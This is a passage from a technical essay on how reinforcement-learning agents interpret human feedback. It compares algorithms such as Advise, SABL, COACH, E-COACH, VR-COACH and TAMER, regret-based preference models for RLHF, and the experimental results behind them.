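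Suppose the dog's own experience gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the bed, the short path and the long path. The two "bads" above give 0.17, 0.67 and 0.17. Multiplying the two probabilities for each action and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives 0.05, 0.63 and 0.32, so the dog now favours the short path. Each source affects the result only to the extent that it favours some actions over others.

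Griffith and colleagues used a simulated trainer with a hand-made list of correct actions so that they could control the quality of the feedback. They varied how often the trainer gave feedback and how often it was right as it taught agents to play small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. They compared Advise with three of the methods that Knox and Stone used to combine feedback with reward. The table gives the total reward over 300 games as a share of the maximum, relative to the result without a trainer, so a negative number means the feedback lowered the reward. The first figure in each cell is for Pac-Man and the second is for Frogger.

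| Feedback | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, always right | 0.77 / 0.45 | 0.58 / 0.16 | 0.34 / 0.07 | 0.54 / 0.11 |
| One action in ten, always right | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.16 / 0.04 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.14 / 0.03 |
| Half of actions, 80% right | 0.13 / 0.22 | 0.25 / 0.09 | −0.18 / 0.01 | 0.17 / 0.05 |
| Every action, 55% right | −0.01 / 0.02 | −0.33 / 0.05 | −2.87 / −0.32 | −0.47 / 0 |

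(The original table swaps the settings for sparse and unreliable feedback; the rows here follow the paper's text and graphs.)

Advise did best in both games when feedback was perfect or sparse, and it did almost no harm when the labels were close to random. But the researchers gave it the true value of $C$, while they kept the other methods at settings tuned for perfect feedback. Part of its lead therefore comes from having the correct figure for the trainer's reliability. The simulated trainer also fitted the assumption that each state has one correct action, because the researchers put a small penalty on any equally good alternative.

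Griffith and colleagues then gave Advise the wrong value of $C$. When the true value was 0.8, the agent gained almost nothing from the feedback with an estimate of 0.55, but learned faster with an estimate of 1 than with the correct value. This is probably because an agent that trusts the labels completely takes whichever action has the highest count of "good" minus "bad" labels. A mistaken "bad" then rules out the right action only until the other actions have received as many, which happens quickly if the trainer comments on half of all actions. Griffith and colleagues warn that when feedback is rarer, overestimating $C$ can leave the agent with a poor policy.

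### People as labellers

Cederborg and colleagues repeated the Pac-Man experiment with 26 volunteers, using the formula that allows several correct actions and assuming $C$ = 0.7. The volunteers labelled moves in recorded games, and an agent then used the labels while it learned from the game's reward. Over 1,000 games, it averaged 462 points on one board, compared with 426 without a teacher, and 413 on another, compared with 354.

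Surprisingly, people taught better than a simulated teacher that had been given a winning policy, whose labels led to averages of 444 and 372. The simulated teacher punished every move that departed from its policy, even those that would have won the game another way. The volunteers seem to have pressed "good" for any sensible move. Their labels were closer to "acceptable" than "best", and a person with that standard might well praise the dog's long path.

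On average, the volunteers were silent about 30 per cent of the time. The agent performed better when it counted silence as "good" than when it counted it as "bad", even when the volunteers had been told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. This may be because most of the recorded moves were better than random ones, so even labelling every move "good" worked better than labelling every move "bad".

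### What silence means

Advise ignores silence. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) argue that this discards evidence, because silence has a meaning that depends on the trainer's style. Silence suggests a mistake if the trainer praises nearly every correct action, and a correct action if the trainer punishes nearly every mistake.

Their algorithm, SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning), describes a trainer with three numbers. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent after an action they consider correct with probability μ⁺, and stays silent after one they consider wrong with probability μ⁻. The probability of each response is then:

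| Response | If the action is correct | If the action is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁺) | ε(1 − μ⁺) |
| "Bad" | ε(1 − μ⁻) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁻) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ | εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ |

After every action, SABL multiplies each candidate's probability by the matching entry, rescales, and takes the most probable action next time. A "good" always favours the action by (1 − ε) to ε, whatever the trainer's style. When μ⁺ and μ⁻ are equal, silence is equally likely in both columns and has no effect, so SABL makes the same calculation as Advise with $C$ = 1 − ε.

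If a trainer mostly praises, with ε = 0.05, μ⁺ = 0.1 and μ⁻ = 0.9, silence has a probability of 0.14 after a correct action and 0.86 after a wrong one. When the dog walks through the flower bed and hears nothing, the probability that this was the right route falls from 0.33 to 0.08. If the trainer mostly punishes, with μ⁺ and μ⁻ swapped, the same probability rises from 0.33 to 0.75.

An agent rarely knows the trainer's style in advance. A second algorithm, I-SABL, infers it from states where the presses have already made the correct action fairly clear. It starts with a guess at the trainer's policy, works out which silence rates would fit the feedback so far, and uses them to improve the guess, repeating this until the policy stops changing. In each state it chooses the action with the highest score

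$$\alpha\,(\text{goods} - \text{bads}) + \beta\,(\text{silences})$$

where α is positive here and β takes its sign from what silence appears to mean.

### Tests with live and simulated trainers

Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues first reported the user studies in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014). Volunteers taught a virtual dog to chase rats that appeared at 12 points around a field, and for each point one of four directions was correct. Of the 227 training sessions, there were 125 in which trainers mostly praised, 93 in which they responded to both correct and wrong actions, 6 in which they mostly punished and 3 in which they rarely responded. The researchers had recruited some of these volunteers from dog-training forums. Paid online workers who trained the same dog responded to both correct and wrong actions in about 85 per cent of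 sessions and mostly praised in only 14 per cent.

The first study compared SABL, set to ignore silence, with two algorithms that treated feedback as a number and averaged it. One ignored silence, as TAMER does, and the other counted it as zero. SABL learned the whole task in 53 per cent of sessions, compared with 17 and 19 per cent for the others. In the second study, which had more experienced dog trainers, I-SABL succeeded in 50 per cent of sessions and SABL in 23 per cent. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01).

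The second comparison is cleaner. In the first, SABL used only the last press after each action, which let trainers correct a mistake immediately, while the other algorithms added up all the presses. Reading feedback as a label may therefore account for only part of the gain. The task also suits labels unusually well, since each rat has one correct response and the dog's choice doesn't affect which rat comes next.

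Loftin and colleagues used a simulated trainer and a grid of 225 cells to test a task in which actions had longer-term consequences. The agent chose among 192 policies, one for each combination of 48 goals and four rules about obstacles, and every response changed the probability of all of them. The agent could therefore infer the goal from labels on single steps, if that goal was on its list. With a trainer who mostly praised, I-SABL identified the policy after 69 steps on average, while SABL needed 153 when it ignored silence. When SABL instead assumed that the trainer mostly punished, it failed in most runs because it treated silence after a mistake as approval.

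Neither algorithm allows for a trainer whose style changes. One volunteer rewarded every correct response at first and only occasional ones later, while ignoring mistakes throughout. With the settings above for a trainer who mostly praises, nine silences outweigh five "goods", so SABL could abandon a correct action that the trainer had stopped praising because they considered it learned. I-SABL can revise its estimates of the silence rates, but it fits a single pair of rates to the whole history.

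### Would a finer scale help?

A label has no magnitude, which would be a serious loss if people could report magnitude reliably. *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* tested this reliability with 90 online workers, who watched three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half rated each movement "good" or "bad", and the other half gave it a whole number from 0 to 10. The workers were not told that the second hundred clips repeated the first hundred.

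Workers with two buttons gave the same answer to both showings 76.3 per cent of the time. If their opinions stayed the same and their slips were independent, that rate implies a $C$ of about 0.86, though this estimate doesn't account for mistakes that a person makes consistently. Workers with the scale repeated their exact number 25.2 per cent of the time, came within one point 58.2 per cent of the time and came within two points 77.7 per cent of the time.

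The last figure is no worse than the result for two buttons, and the scale may even do better once chance agreement is taken into account. If every answer were equally likely, random pairs would agree half the time with two buttons and would fall within two points of each other on the scale about 40 per cent of the time. The extra numbers are therefore noisy but still carry some information.

People also varied more in how they used the scale than in how they used two buttons. On average, a worker's ratings on the scale differed significantly from those of 84 per cent of the others in the group, compared with 58 per cent for the buttons. A 7 from one person may mean the same as a 5 from another, so an algorithm that treats the numbers as quantities picks up differences between people as well as between actions. The study found no significant difference between the two kinds of feedback in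 how closely they tracked action values, advantages or the ranking of actions.

Loftin and colleagues had suggested that a stronger signal could mean greater certainty that an action is correct, since a trainer is less likely to give strong praise by mistake. The 2023 study's method, STEADY, similarly estimates which ratings a person uses for good actions and which for bad ones, then converts each rating into a label and a degree of confidence. On the button task, models trained on these converted ratings outperformed models trained on two-button feedback or on the raw numbers.

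## What happens when the trainer and the algorithm assume different meanings

An algorithm's designer decides before training how it will interpret feedback, but the trainer may mean something else by it. Whether this mismatch does harm depends largely on whether the algorithm adds up feedback over time. COACH adds it up, although its designers meant it to interpret feedback as advantage.

### COACH as a policy gradient on rewards

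Real-time COACH multiplies each press by an eligibility trace, which contains fading gradients for the agent's recent actions. Sow and Taylor add up these updates over an episode while holding the policy fixed. If $h_t$ is the feedback at step $t$, the total change is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \sum_t h_t \sum_{k \le t} \lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla\log\pi(a_k \mid s_k)$$

Grouping the terms by action instead of by press gives

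$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \sum_t \nabla\log\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,\big[h_t + \lambda h_{t+1} + \lambda^2 h_{t+2} + \dots\big]$$

The expression in brackets is a return, with feedback as the reward and λ as the discount factor. REINFORCE, the most basic policy gradient algorithm, also weights each action by the return that follows it. COACH's update matches REINFORCE's exactly only if the policy stays the same throughout the episode. But COACH changes the policy at every step, so its trace mixes gradients from slightly different policies.

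A designer may choose λ in COACH to cover the trainer's reaction time, but λ also determines how far ahead the agent looks. On the robot that MacGlashan and colleagues trained, pressing the +4 button a minute after an action still counts 83 per cent as much as pressing it immediately. With λ = 0, only an immediate press counts.

COACH can therefore fall into positive reward cycles. In the earlier example, an agent can finish for one "good" or step back and forth for repeated praise. If the agent finishes half the time when it is next to the goal and λ = 0.95, the bracketed term averages 2.55 for stepping back and 1 for finishing, so COACH makes finishing less likely. This happens whenever λ exceeds about 0.618, however often the agent currently finishes. The Deep COACH experiments used λ = 0.35, well below this threshold.

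The result is different if the trainer reports the true advantage. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, there are no other rewards, and γ = 0.9. For the same agent, finishing has an advantage of +0.16 and stepping back has an advantage of −0.16. Stepping forward again has an advantage of zero, because the agent always does so from that position. The trainer therefore gives no praise for that step, and the agent gains nothing from the cycle.

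Later advantages average to zero, so for any λ the average weight on an action is its own advantage, the first term in the bracket. COACH can therefore be a policy gradient on summed feedback and still correctly treat feedback as advantage.

This cancellation requires feedback to average zero in every state, but real trainers give too much praise for that. In the experiment with the dog that walked perfectly for seven days, correct steps still received feedback of about 0.43 on the last day. If a COACH agent received that much on every step at λ = 0.95, praise on later steps would add about 8 to the weight of any action that kept the episode going and nothing to the weight of one that ended it. A shorter trace reduces this bias but also gives a slow trainer less time to respond.

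### E-COACH and three kinds of feedback

*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) starts from the premise that a designer cannot know in advance which kind of feedback a trainer will choose. It therefore looks for one algorithm that works for three kinds: the reward for the last step, a label for the correct action, and the advantage. Its candidate is E-COACH, the episodic variant that never lets its trace fade and multiplies the update at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. Grouping the updates by action, as before, gives each one the weight

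$$\gamma^t\big[f_t + \gamma f_{t+1} + \gamma^2 f_{t+2} + \dots\big]$$

where $f$ is the feedback. If feedback is reward, the bracket is the ordinary discounted return and E-COACH makes the same expected update as REINFORCE. It therefore converges to a local optimum or a saddle point. The paper itself notes that people don't typically give feedback of this kind.

If feedback is advantage, the later terms cancel as they do for COACH, and the expected update is again the policy gradient.

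According to the paper, the original COACH is flawed because it ignores discounting. In an example with five states, the agent starts in the middle. Going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 at once. Left is better if the discount factor γ is above 0.6, and right is better if it is below. COACH behaves as if γ were 1, according to the paper, so it goes left even when going right is better.

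Sow and Taylor's algebra shows that this objection is too strong. COACH discounts later feedback by λ, so it prefers left only if λ is above 0.6. If the task has γ = 0.5 and the designer also sets λ to 0.5, COACH goes right. The objection still holds for the missing factor $\gamma^t$, discussed earlier. Matching λ to γ can also be difficult in practice, because a slow trainer may need a longer trace than γ allows.

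### When the right action ends the episode

For correct-action feedback, the trainer has a target policy in mind and gives 1 for each action that agrees with it and 0 for any other. E-COACH treats these labels as rewards. The paper first proves a general result: if every policy that maximises the feedback is also optimal for the task, an agent that comes close to maximising the feedback also comes close to the best performance on the task. It then argues that labels meet this condition. An agent that always follows the target policy earns

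$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots$$

Each wrong action removes a term from this sum, so following the target policy must be best.

The sum is infinite, so the proof assumes that correct behaviour never ends the episode, but in many tasks it does. When the dog is one step from the goal, the correct action earns 1 and stops the feedback, while going back and forth is worth 4.74 at γ = 0.9, as in the earlier calculation. The trainer in that example labelled correct actions perfectly, yet the policy that maximises the labels never reaches the goal. The paper makes the same argument for Q-learning, and the same counterexample applies.

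The theorem holds for tasks that never end. It can also hold for a task with a goal if the program treats the goal as a state where the dog stays and earns 1 at every step. Finishing is then worth 10 at γ = 0.9, more than twice as much as the cycle. Without this change, E-COACH can still succeed in some episodic tasks, and it did learn from labels in the paper's simulations.

Punishing wrong actions is a less reliable remedy. If a wrong action earns −1 instead of 0, the dog no longer gains by stepping back and forth. But it can still gain from a longer loop if a wrong turn beside the goal takes it back to the start, from which four correct steps return it to the same place. Each round brings one "bad" and four "goods". At γ = 0.9, repeating this forever is worth about 5.1, so the dog still does better by not reaching the goal.

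Labelling correct actions 0 and wrong ones −1 avoids the problem. The highest total an agent can earn is then zero, and it earns that only by acting correctly at every step, whether or not doing so ends the episode. This scheme requires the trainer to punish every mistake and never praise, which few people do.

The general result also depends on E-COACH getting close to a policy that is best overall for the feedback, but the paper shows only that E-COACH reaches a local optimum or a saddle point. So even in a task that never ends, the proof doesn't rule out an agent settling on a policy different from the trainer's.

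### Adding a critic

If COACH is already a reward learner, designers can improve it with standard methods for learning from rewards. Sow and Taylor take this step with VR-COACH (Variance-Reduced COACH), which restores the learned critic that COACH had removed. The critic $V_w$, with weights $w$, predicts the discounted sum of future feedback from each state. After each step, the algorithm computes

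$$\delta_t = h_t + \gamma V_w(s_{t+1}) - V_w(s_t)$$

and makes two updates:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\delta_t\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \beta\,\delta_t\,\nabla_w V_w(s_t)$$

The first changes the policy, and the second, with its own step size β, improves the prediction.

The critic in VR-COACH makes learning steadier in two ways. REINFORCE weights an action by all the presses that follow it, including many that concern other actions. VR-COACH replaces these later presses with the critic's prediction. It also subtracts the feedback the critic predicted before the action. If a trainer praises nearly everything, REINFORCE gives every action a large positive weight, which makes the differences between good and bad actions hard to detect. Subtracting the predicted feedback leaves mainly those differences.

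The agent can also learn while the trainer is silent. Suppose a trainer presses "good" only when the dog reaches the goal, and the critic has learned values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for the last three positions before the goal. If the dog moves forward from the middle position in silence, δ is 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0. If it steps back, δ is 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.17, so that step becomes less likely even though the trainer didn't press "bad". COACH without a critic would leave the policy unchanged in both cases.

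But the critic makes the algorithm treat feedback as reward, which causes trouble when a trainer stops praising a behaviour the agent has learned. Suppose the dog has earned a "good" on every step of a continuing task, so the critic predicts 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in every state. When the trainer stops giving feedback, δ becomes 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. The missing praise acts as a punishment and makes the correct action less likely, until the critic's predictions fall.

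Praise can have the same effect at the end of an episode. If the dog usually earns praise by circling next to the goal, the critic may predict 4 for that position. Finishing with one "good" then gives δ = 1 − 4 = −3, which makes the dog less likely to take the final step even though the trainer praised it.

None of this happens if feedback is the true advantage. The expected sum of future advantages is zero, so an accurate critic predicts zero everywhere and VR-COACH reduces to COACH without an eligibility trace. The critic also provides no benefit in that case, so VR-COACH's benefits depend on feedback that is not the true advantage.

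### Advantage feedback for other algorithms

*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* also considers what TAMER and Q-learning do with advantage feedback. TAMER would need to update its predictions as the advantages change. The paper argues that choosing the action with the highest prediction should then be optimal, because the action with the largest advantage is always best.

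The action with the largest advantage is the best one given what the agent currently does next, but it is the best overall only if those later choices are already good. In the earlier example, pushing the gate had an advantage of −1.06 because the dog usually turned back afterwards, although the best route began there. Repeatedly choosing the action with the largest advantage can eventually lead to the best policy, but only if the agent also gets feedback in the states where it now makes poor choices.

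Q-learning has a different problem because it adds up the advantages as if they were fixed rewards. The advantages change when the policy changes, and the policy changes when the agent learns from them. The paper does not prove that this process converges. It conjectures that gradually reducing the step size might help, and reports that Q-learning often works well in practice.

A comparison with the best available behaviour would remove this instability. The optimal advantage is

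$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

where $Q^*$ and $V^*$ are the values under the best possible policy. It doesn't depend on what the agent currently does. For the dog, it is −5.10 for the flower bed, 0 for the short path and −1.54 for the long path throughout training. It is never positive, because no action can improve on the best one.

### Preferences and regret

The optimal advantage has become important in a related setting, where a person compares two recordings of behaviour instead of pressing a button after each action. An algorithm then searches for a reward function that explains the person's choices. This is a common form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers also use to train language models.

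Most such algorithms assume that people prefer the recording with the higher partial return, meaning the sum of the rewards within it. For two segments of behaviour, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the usual model is

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(G_1-G_2)}}$$

where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are their partial returns. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose replacing partial return with regret, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best decisions:

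$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t \in \sigma} \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big] = -\sum_{t \in \sigma} A^*(s_t,a_t)$$

The formula for the choice stays the same, but the segment with the lower regret is now more likely to win.

Suppose a person compares the dog's first two steps on the short path with its first two on the long one. Neither segment contains any reward, so the partial return model predicts an even split. The long path has a regret of 1.54 and the short one a regret of 0, so the regret model predicts that 82 per cent of choices will favour the short path. A person who can see where the two paths lead would probably choose the short one.

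The models also differ when luck affects the outcome. Buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but it also has positive regret because it was a poor decision. Knox and colleagues think people can judge either outcomes or decisions, depending on how they are asked.

In a test of the models, people learned the rules and rewards of a delivery game, then compared short recordings of a van. The filtered data contained 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model predicted these preferences better than the partial return model, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62. Guessing gives a loss of 0.69. The typical probability assigned to people's answers was therefore about 57 per cent for regret, 54 per cent for partial return and 50 per cent for guessing, so both models left most of the variation unexplained. Even when the difference in partial return was the same,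 people tended to favour the recording that left the van in a better position relative to where it had started.

Reward functions learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often when the algorithm had fewer than about 100 preferences. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. The regret model's main benefit, at least in this one game, was therefore that it needed fewer preferences.

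The partial return model has another weakness. Algorithms usually compare segments of equal length, so adding the same amount to every reward raises both totals equally and leaves the predicted choice unchanged. But in a task that ends at a goal, this shift can change which behaviour is best, as it did for the dog. More data can't show whether the original or the shifted reward function is right under this model, but the regret model predicts different choices for the two because the shift changes which actions are best.

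### When an algorithm mistakes optimal advantage for reward

If people's choices follow regret but the algorithm assumes they follow partial return, the algorithm still finds a function whose sums explain the choices. That function approximates the optimal advantage, according to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023). The algorithm then treats this function as reward and looks for the policy with the highest total.

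With the exact optimal advantage, this mistake does no harm to the final policy. In every state, at least one action has an optimal advantage of 0 and none has more. An agent can therefore earn a total of 0 by always choosing such an action, and it can't do better. Any other action costs something immediately, and later actions can't win it back because none earns a positive amount. For the new reward, then, every state has an optimal value of 0, and

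$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = A^*(s,a) + \gamma \times 0 = A^*(s,a)$$

The best policies are the same for any discount factor, and the agent can find them without planning by choosing the action with the highest immediate reward.

Labels of 0 for correct actions and −1 for mistakes work for the same reason, but action values, as shown earlier, can't safely be added up.

Treating optimal advantages as reward can speed up learning. The agent gets all the information about a decision at once, so it doesn't have to trace a distant reward back to the action that earned it. In simulations by Knox and colleagues, Q-learning learned faster from both the exact and the approximate optimal advantage than from the true reward. But an agent that already has these advantages can choose the action with the highest one, so further learning wastes time and data.

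The danger comes from approximation errors. A learned function may give the best action in a state a value slightly above or below 0. The algorithm may also make the same error everywhere, because comparisons of equal-length segments don't reveal a constant shift.

In a task where each step gives a reward of −1 and future rewards aren't discounted, stepping forward from next to the goal has an optimal advantage of 0. Stepping back has an advantage of −2 because it wastes two steps. If the learned advantages are all 1.1 too high, they become 1.1 for a step forward and −0.9 for a step back. Going back and forth then adds 0.2 each round without limit, so an agent that maximizes the sum of these values never finishes. An agent that picks the action with the highest value steps forward and reaches the goal.

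If the values are too low, the summing agent is too inclined to end the episode. Suppose every value is 0.5 too low, the goal is ten steps away, and jumping into a pit next to the agent has an optimal advantage of −3. Walking to the goal gives a total of −5 and jumping into the pit gives −3.5, so the agent jumps. A myopic agent would still walk to the goal.

Knox and colleagues tested this explanation in 90 small grid worlds with simulated preferences. They predicted that a summing agent would avoid ending the episode if any loop of actions had a positive total, and would seek an ending if every loop had a negative total. Summing and myopic agents performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and 73 of those fitted the prediction. They performed equally well in the other runs, so the mistake was often harmless, but a designer would not know in advance which runs it would affect.

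One remedy is to subtract the highest learned value in each state, which makes the maximum exactly 0. In the same 90 worlds, this removed the difference between the two methods. Knox and colleagues don't recommend it, because it could change the best policy if people had judged partial return. They prefer to include segments that continue after the task ends, with a reward of 0 for each further step. These segments give the algorithm a fixed zero point and brought the maximum values closer to 0, though not all the way.

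The distinction also applies to language models. Developers often train a model to give responses that score well on a learned reward function, treating each response as a single decision with γ = 0 even when the conversation continues. The computation is the same whether the scores are read as rewards or as optimal advantages, but Knox and colleagues point out that setting γ = 0 is arbitrary if they are rewards and makes no difference if they are optimal advantages. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) proposes a third interpretation for scores given partway through a response. Nikulkov trains the reward model so that its score after each word fragment predicts the final score, so the same model can serve as the critic during training.

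### Changing how people express preferences

Designers can also keep the algorithm unchanged and ask people to give the kind of feedback it assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this with a version of the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Every group learned the game's rewards beforehand. The researchers tried to change only how people used those rewards to compare two paths, not what they wanted the van to achieve.

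The strongest intervention displayed each path's partial return or regret beside it, without telling people to use the number. In both cases, people's choices fitted the corresponding model better than a control group's did (p < 0.01, with about 40 people per group). This shows that people's choices can be shifted toward either model, but a designer who could calculate these numbers would already know the reward function and wouldn't need the preferences.

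A more practical approach was to teach people to calculate one of the quantities before they made any comparisons. With ten people in each group, training again moved choices towards the intended model (p < 0.01 for both). Reward functions learned after training in regret led to near-optimal driving more often. Those learned after training in partial return produced worse results than those learned without training, even though people's choices matched the algorithm's assumption more closely. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the partial return model's inability to identify some reward functions.

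In a further experiment, people trained in the delivery game but gave their preferences in a different game about a spaceship. Training in partial return carried over to the new game (p < 0.01), but training in regret had no measurable effect on how well people's choices fitted the regret model. The regret group also reported more trouble concentrating, so fatigue may explain the result. Regret training also had less room to improve the fit, because the untrained group's choices already fitted regret better than the partial return group's choices fitted partial return.

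The simplest intervention changed only the question. Of three groups of nine people, the control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", another was asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and the third was asked which path reflected better decision-making. The outcomes question produced a small shift towards partial return (p < 0.05), and the decision-making question produced no significant shift. Both still led to near-optimal reward functions more often than the control question.

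In a final experiment, the researchers added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, so that a good decision could have a bad outcome. They asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", expecting them to judge by where the van ended up as well as by the reward along the way. Instead, the only significant effect was a shift towards judging by regret, which measures the quality of the decision. Designers would therefore need to test whether a question produces the intended meaning before relying on it.

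The significance tests compared individual answers, and in the smaller studies ten people gave about 500 answers in total. Answers from the same person are likely to be similar, so the p-values probably overstate how well the results would hold for new people. The studies also asked people to compare recordings, not to give live feedback. The experiment in which instructions changed what trainers meant by silence suggests that instructions could also shape what they mean by live feedback. A designer using COACH might ask trainers, "Was that better than usual?", and one using TAMER might ask, "Was that a good choice, considering where it leads?"

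### Which combinations work

The table compares what the trainer means with how each algorithm uses the feedback. It assumes that the agent tries every action often enough and that the trainer can report the intended quantity accurately, which a trainer cannot do with only two buttons.

| Trainer's meaning | TAMER | COACH | E-COACH | Q-learning with high γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the step | Fails if the benefit comes later | Maximises the sum locally, with λ as the discount factor | Reaches a local optimum or saddle point | Finds the best policy in small tasks |
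| Action value | Chooses the best action | Works at λ = 0; a long trace counts later rewards repeatedly | Counts later rewards repeatedly | Counts later rewards repeatedly |
| Correct action (1 or 0) | Chooses the correct action | Works at λ = 0; a long trace can make the agent avoid finishing | Can learn the target policy if correct behaviour doesn't end the episode; otherwise may avoid finishing | Learns the target policy if correct behaviour doesn't end the episode; otherwise may avoid finishing |
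| Advantage over current behaviour | Can work if predictions keep up with the changing feedback | Correct average direction for any λ, apart from the missing γᵗ | Reaches a local optimum or saddle point | Often works, but without a proof |
| Optimal advantage | Chooses the best action | Preserves the best policies; errors can create loops if λ is high | Preserves the best policies; errors can create loops if γ is high | Preserves the best policies; errors can create loops |

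## Experiments on which reading learns faster

An algorithm can interpret feedback correctly and still learn too slowly for a trainer who has only ten minutes. Several experiments have compared how fast algorithms learn when they interpret feedback differently. In most of them, the algorithms also differ in how far back in time they apply feedback, whether they reuse old feedback or what kind of network they use, so the fastest algorithm does not necessarily interpret feedback best.

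### Three simulated trainers in a grid

MacGlashan and colleagues made the most systematic comparison. They used an 8 by 5 grid, a larger version of the layout in their virtual-dog experiment. The agent starts in one corner and gets a reward of 5 for reaching the other end of the same edge. Each of the six cells in between gives a reward of -1. Walking straight through them takes seven moves, and going around them takes nine.

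A program played the trainer and responded to every move in one of three styles:

- Task feedback is the reward itself: +5 at the goal, −1 for a forbidden cell and 0 otherwise.
- Action feedback also gives +1 for a move that agrees with an optimal policy.
- Improvement feedback is the exact advantage of the move over the learner's current policy.

Task feedback suits Q-learning, action feedback suits TAMER and improvement feedback suits COACH. The researchers ran every combination of feedback and algorithm 99 times and recorded the median number of steps to the goal. They ended any episode that reached 1,000 steps. They set λ to 0 in COACH's trace, so each signal affected only the latest action.

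| Feedback | Q-learning (γ = 0.99) | TAMER | COACH (λ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Learned best | Could fail to learn | Did poorly |
| Action | Failed | Did slightly better than COACH | Learned well |
| Improvement | Struggled; 14% of runs still did badly after 100 episodes | Did very badly for about ten episodes; 29% of runs never improved | Learned best |

Every algorithm did best with the feedback that matched its assumptions. Q-learning failed with action feedback because the agent could keep collecting positive reward by repeating a cycle of moves. Stepping back and forth beside the goal gave a discounted return of about 50 at γ = 0.99, while reaching the goal earned about 5.

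COACH did poorly with task feedback because its trace parameter λ was 0, so the +5 at the goal reinforced only the last move. When MacGlashan and colleagues set λ to 0.9, COACH learned reasonable behaviour, though more slowly than Q-learning. They conclude that COACH handles several kinds of feedback well, but they report results with λ = 0.9 only for task feedback. With action feedback and λ = 0.9, going back and forth would be worth up to 4.74, just under the +5 for finishing, so a single value of λ might not work well for all three styles of feedback.

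TAMER's small lead with action feedback may also come from the settings. In TAMER, a move's first +1 raises its score from 0 to 0.2. If there are four possible moves and the others still have scores of 0, the agent then chooses this move 85 per cent of the time and tries the others the rest of the time. In COACH, with a step size of 0.05, the first +1 raises the move's probability from 25 to 26 per cent, and reaching 85 per cent would take about 120 such signals in the same cell. A larger step size would reduce that number, whatever the feedback meant.

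The paper's formula for TAMER is the simplified rule described earlier, which keeps a running total of the feedback instead of moving a prediction towards it. The results apply to ordinary TAMER only if the program included the error term missing from the formula. Otherwise, they apply to a different algorithm, in which weak praise can't cause the forgetting seen on the robot.

The missing term matters little for task and action feedback, because the feedback for a given move never changes. It matters more for improvement feedback, which changes as the dog's usual behaviour improves. Suppose our dog gets +3.56 the first ten times it takes the long path and −1.54 each time after that. With α = 0.2, a running total falls below zero after 24 negative signals, while a prediction does so after six.

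The number of steps to the goal is an imperfect measure of learning, because an agent that walks straight through the forbidden cells takes seven steps and scores better than one that takes the correct nine-step route. The median number of steps also hides failed runs. After about ten episodes of improvement feedback, the median TAMER run did roughly as well as COACH, although 29 per cent of TAMER runs timed out in every episode. If all the other TAMER runs took nine steps, the median would be nine and the mean nearly 300.

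### A second grid with a different result

*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* reports a similar test in a 10-by-10 grid. The researchers ran Q-learning, TAMER and E-COACH ten times each, for 150 episodes of up to 1,000 steps, and plotted the mean reward. Q-learning and E-COACH succeeded with all three kinds of feedback. TAMER did well with labels for correct actions, but it did poorly with reward feedback and had difficulty with advantage feedback.

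Q-learning's success with labels is surprising. The trainer's labels of 1 and 0 included no bonus at the goal, so finishing is worth more than going back and forth only if γ is below about 0.62, as calculated earlier. With the +5 that MacGlashan and colleagues used, finishing is worth more for γ up to about 0.9. The second grid should therefore have been more prone to positive reward cycles. The discount factor for these runs, which the paper does not give, may have been low, or the program may have let the agent go on collecting 1s after it reached the goal.

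Chance could explain part of the disagreement about advantage feedback. If Q-learning fails in 14 per cent of runs, as it did in the first grid, ten runs will have no failures about 22 per cent of the time. The second experiment also trained each agent for 50 more episodes.

The two experiments agree more closely about TAMER than they seem to. The later paper cites the earlier one as evidence that TAMER does well with advantage feedback. The median run did do well, but 29 per cent of runs never improved, and a mean over ten runs would reflect such failures. The later version of TAMER includes the error term, so the lack of that term can't be the only reason for TAMER's poor results.

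Lack of exploration may be another reason. The TAMER algorithm printed in the later paper always takes the action with the highest prediction. As with Deep COACH, exact advantage feedback on the agent's usual action would then be zero, and TAMER would keep taking that action.

Some random exploration breaks this deadlock. Suppose our dog normally crosses the flower bed but picks a route at random 20 per cent of the time. Crossing the bed then has an advantage of −0.58 and the short path has an advantage of +4.52, and the dog can learn from both signals. How well an algorithm learns from advantage feedback therefore depends on both how much the agent explores and how it interprets the signal.

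### Five behaviours on a robot

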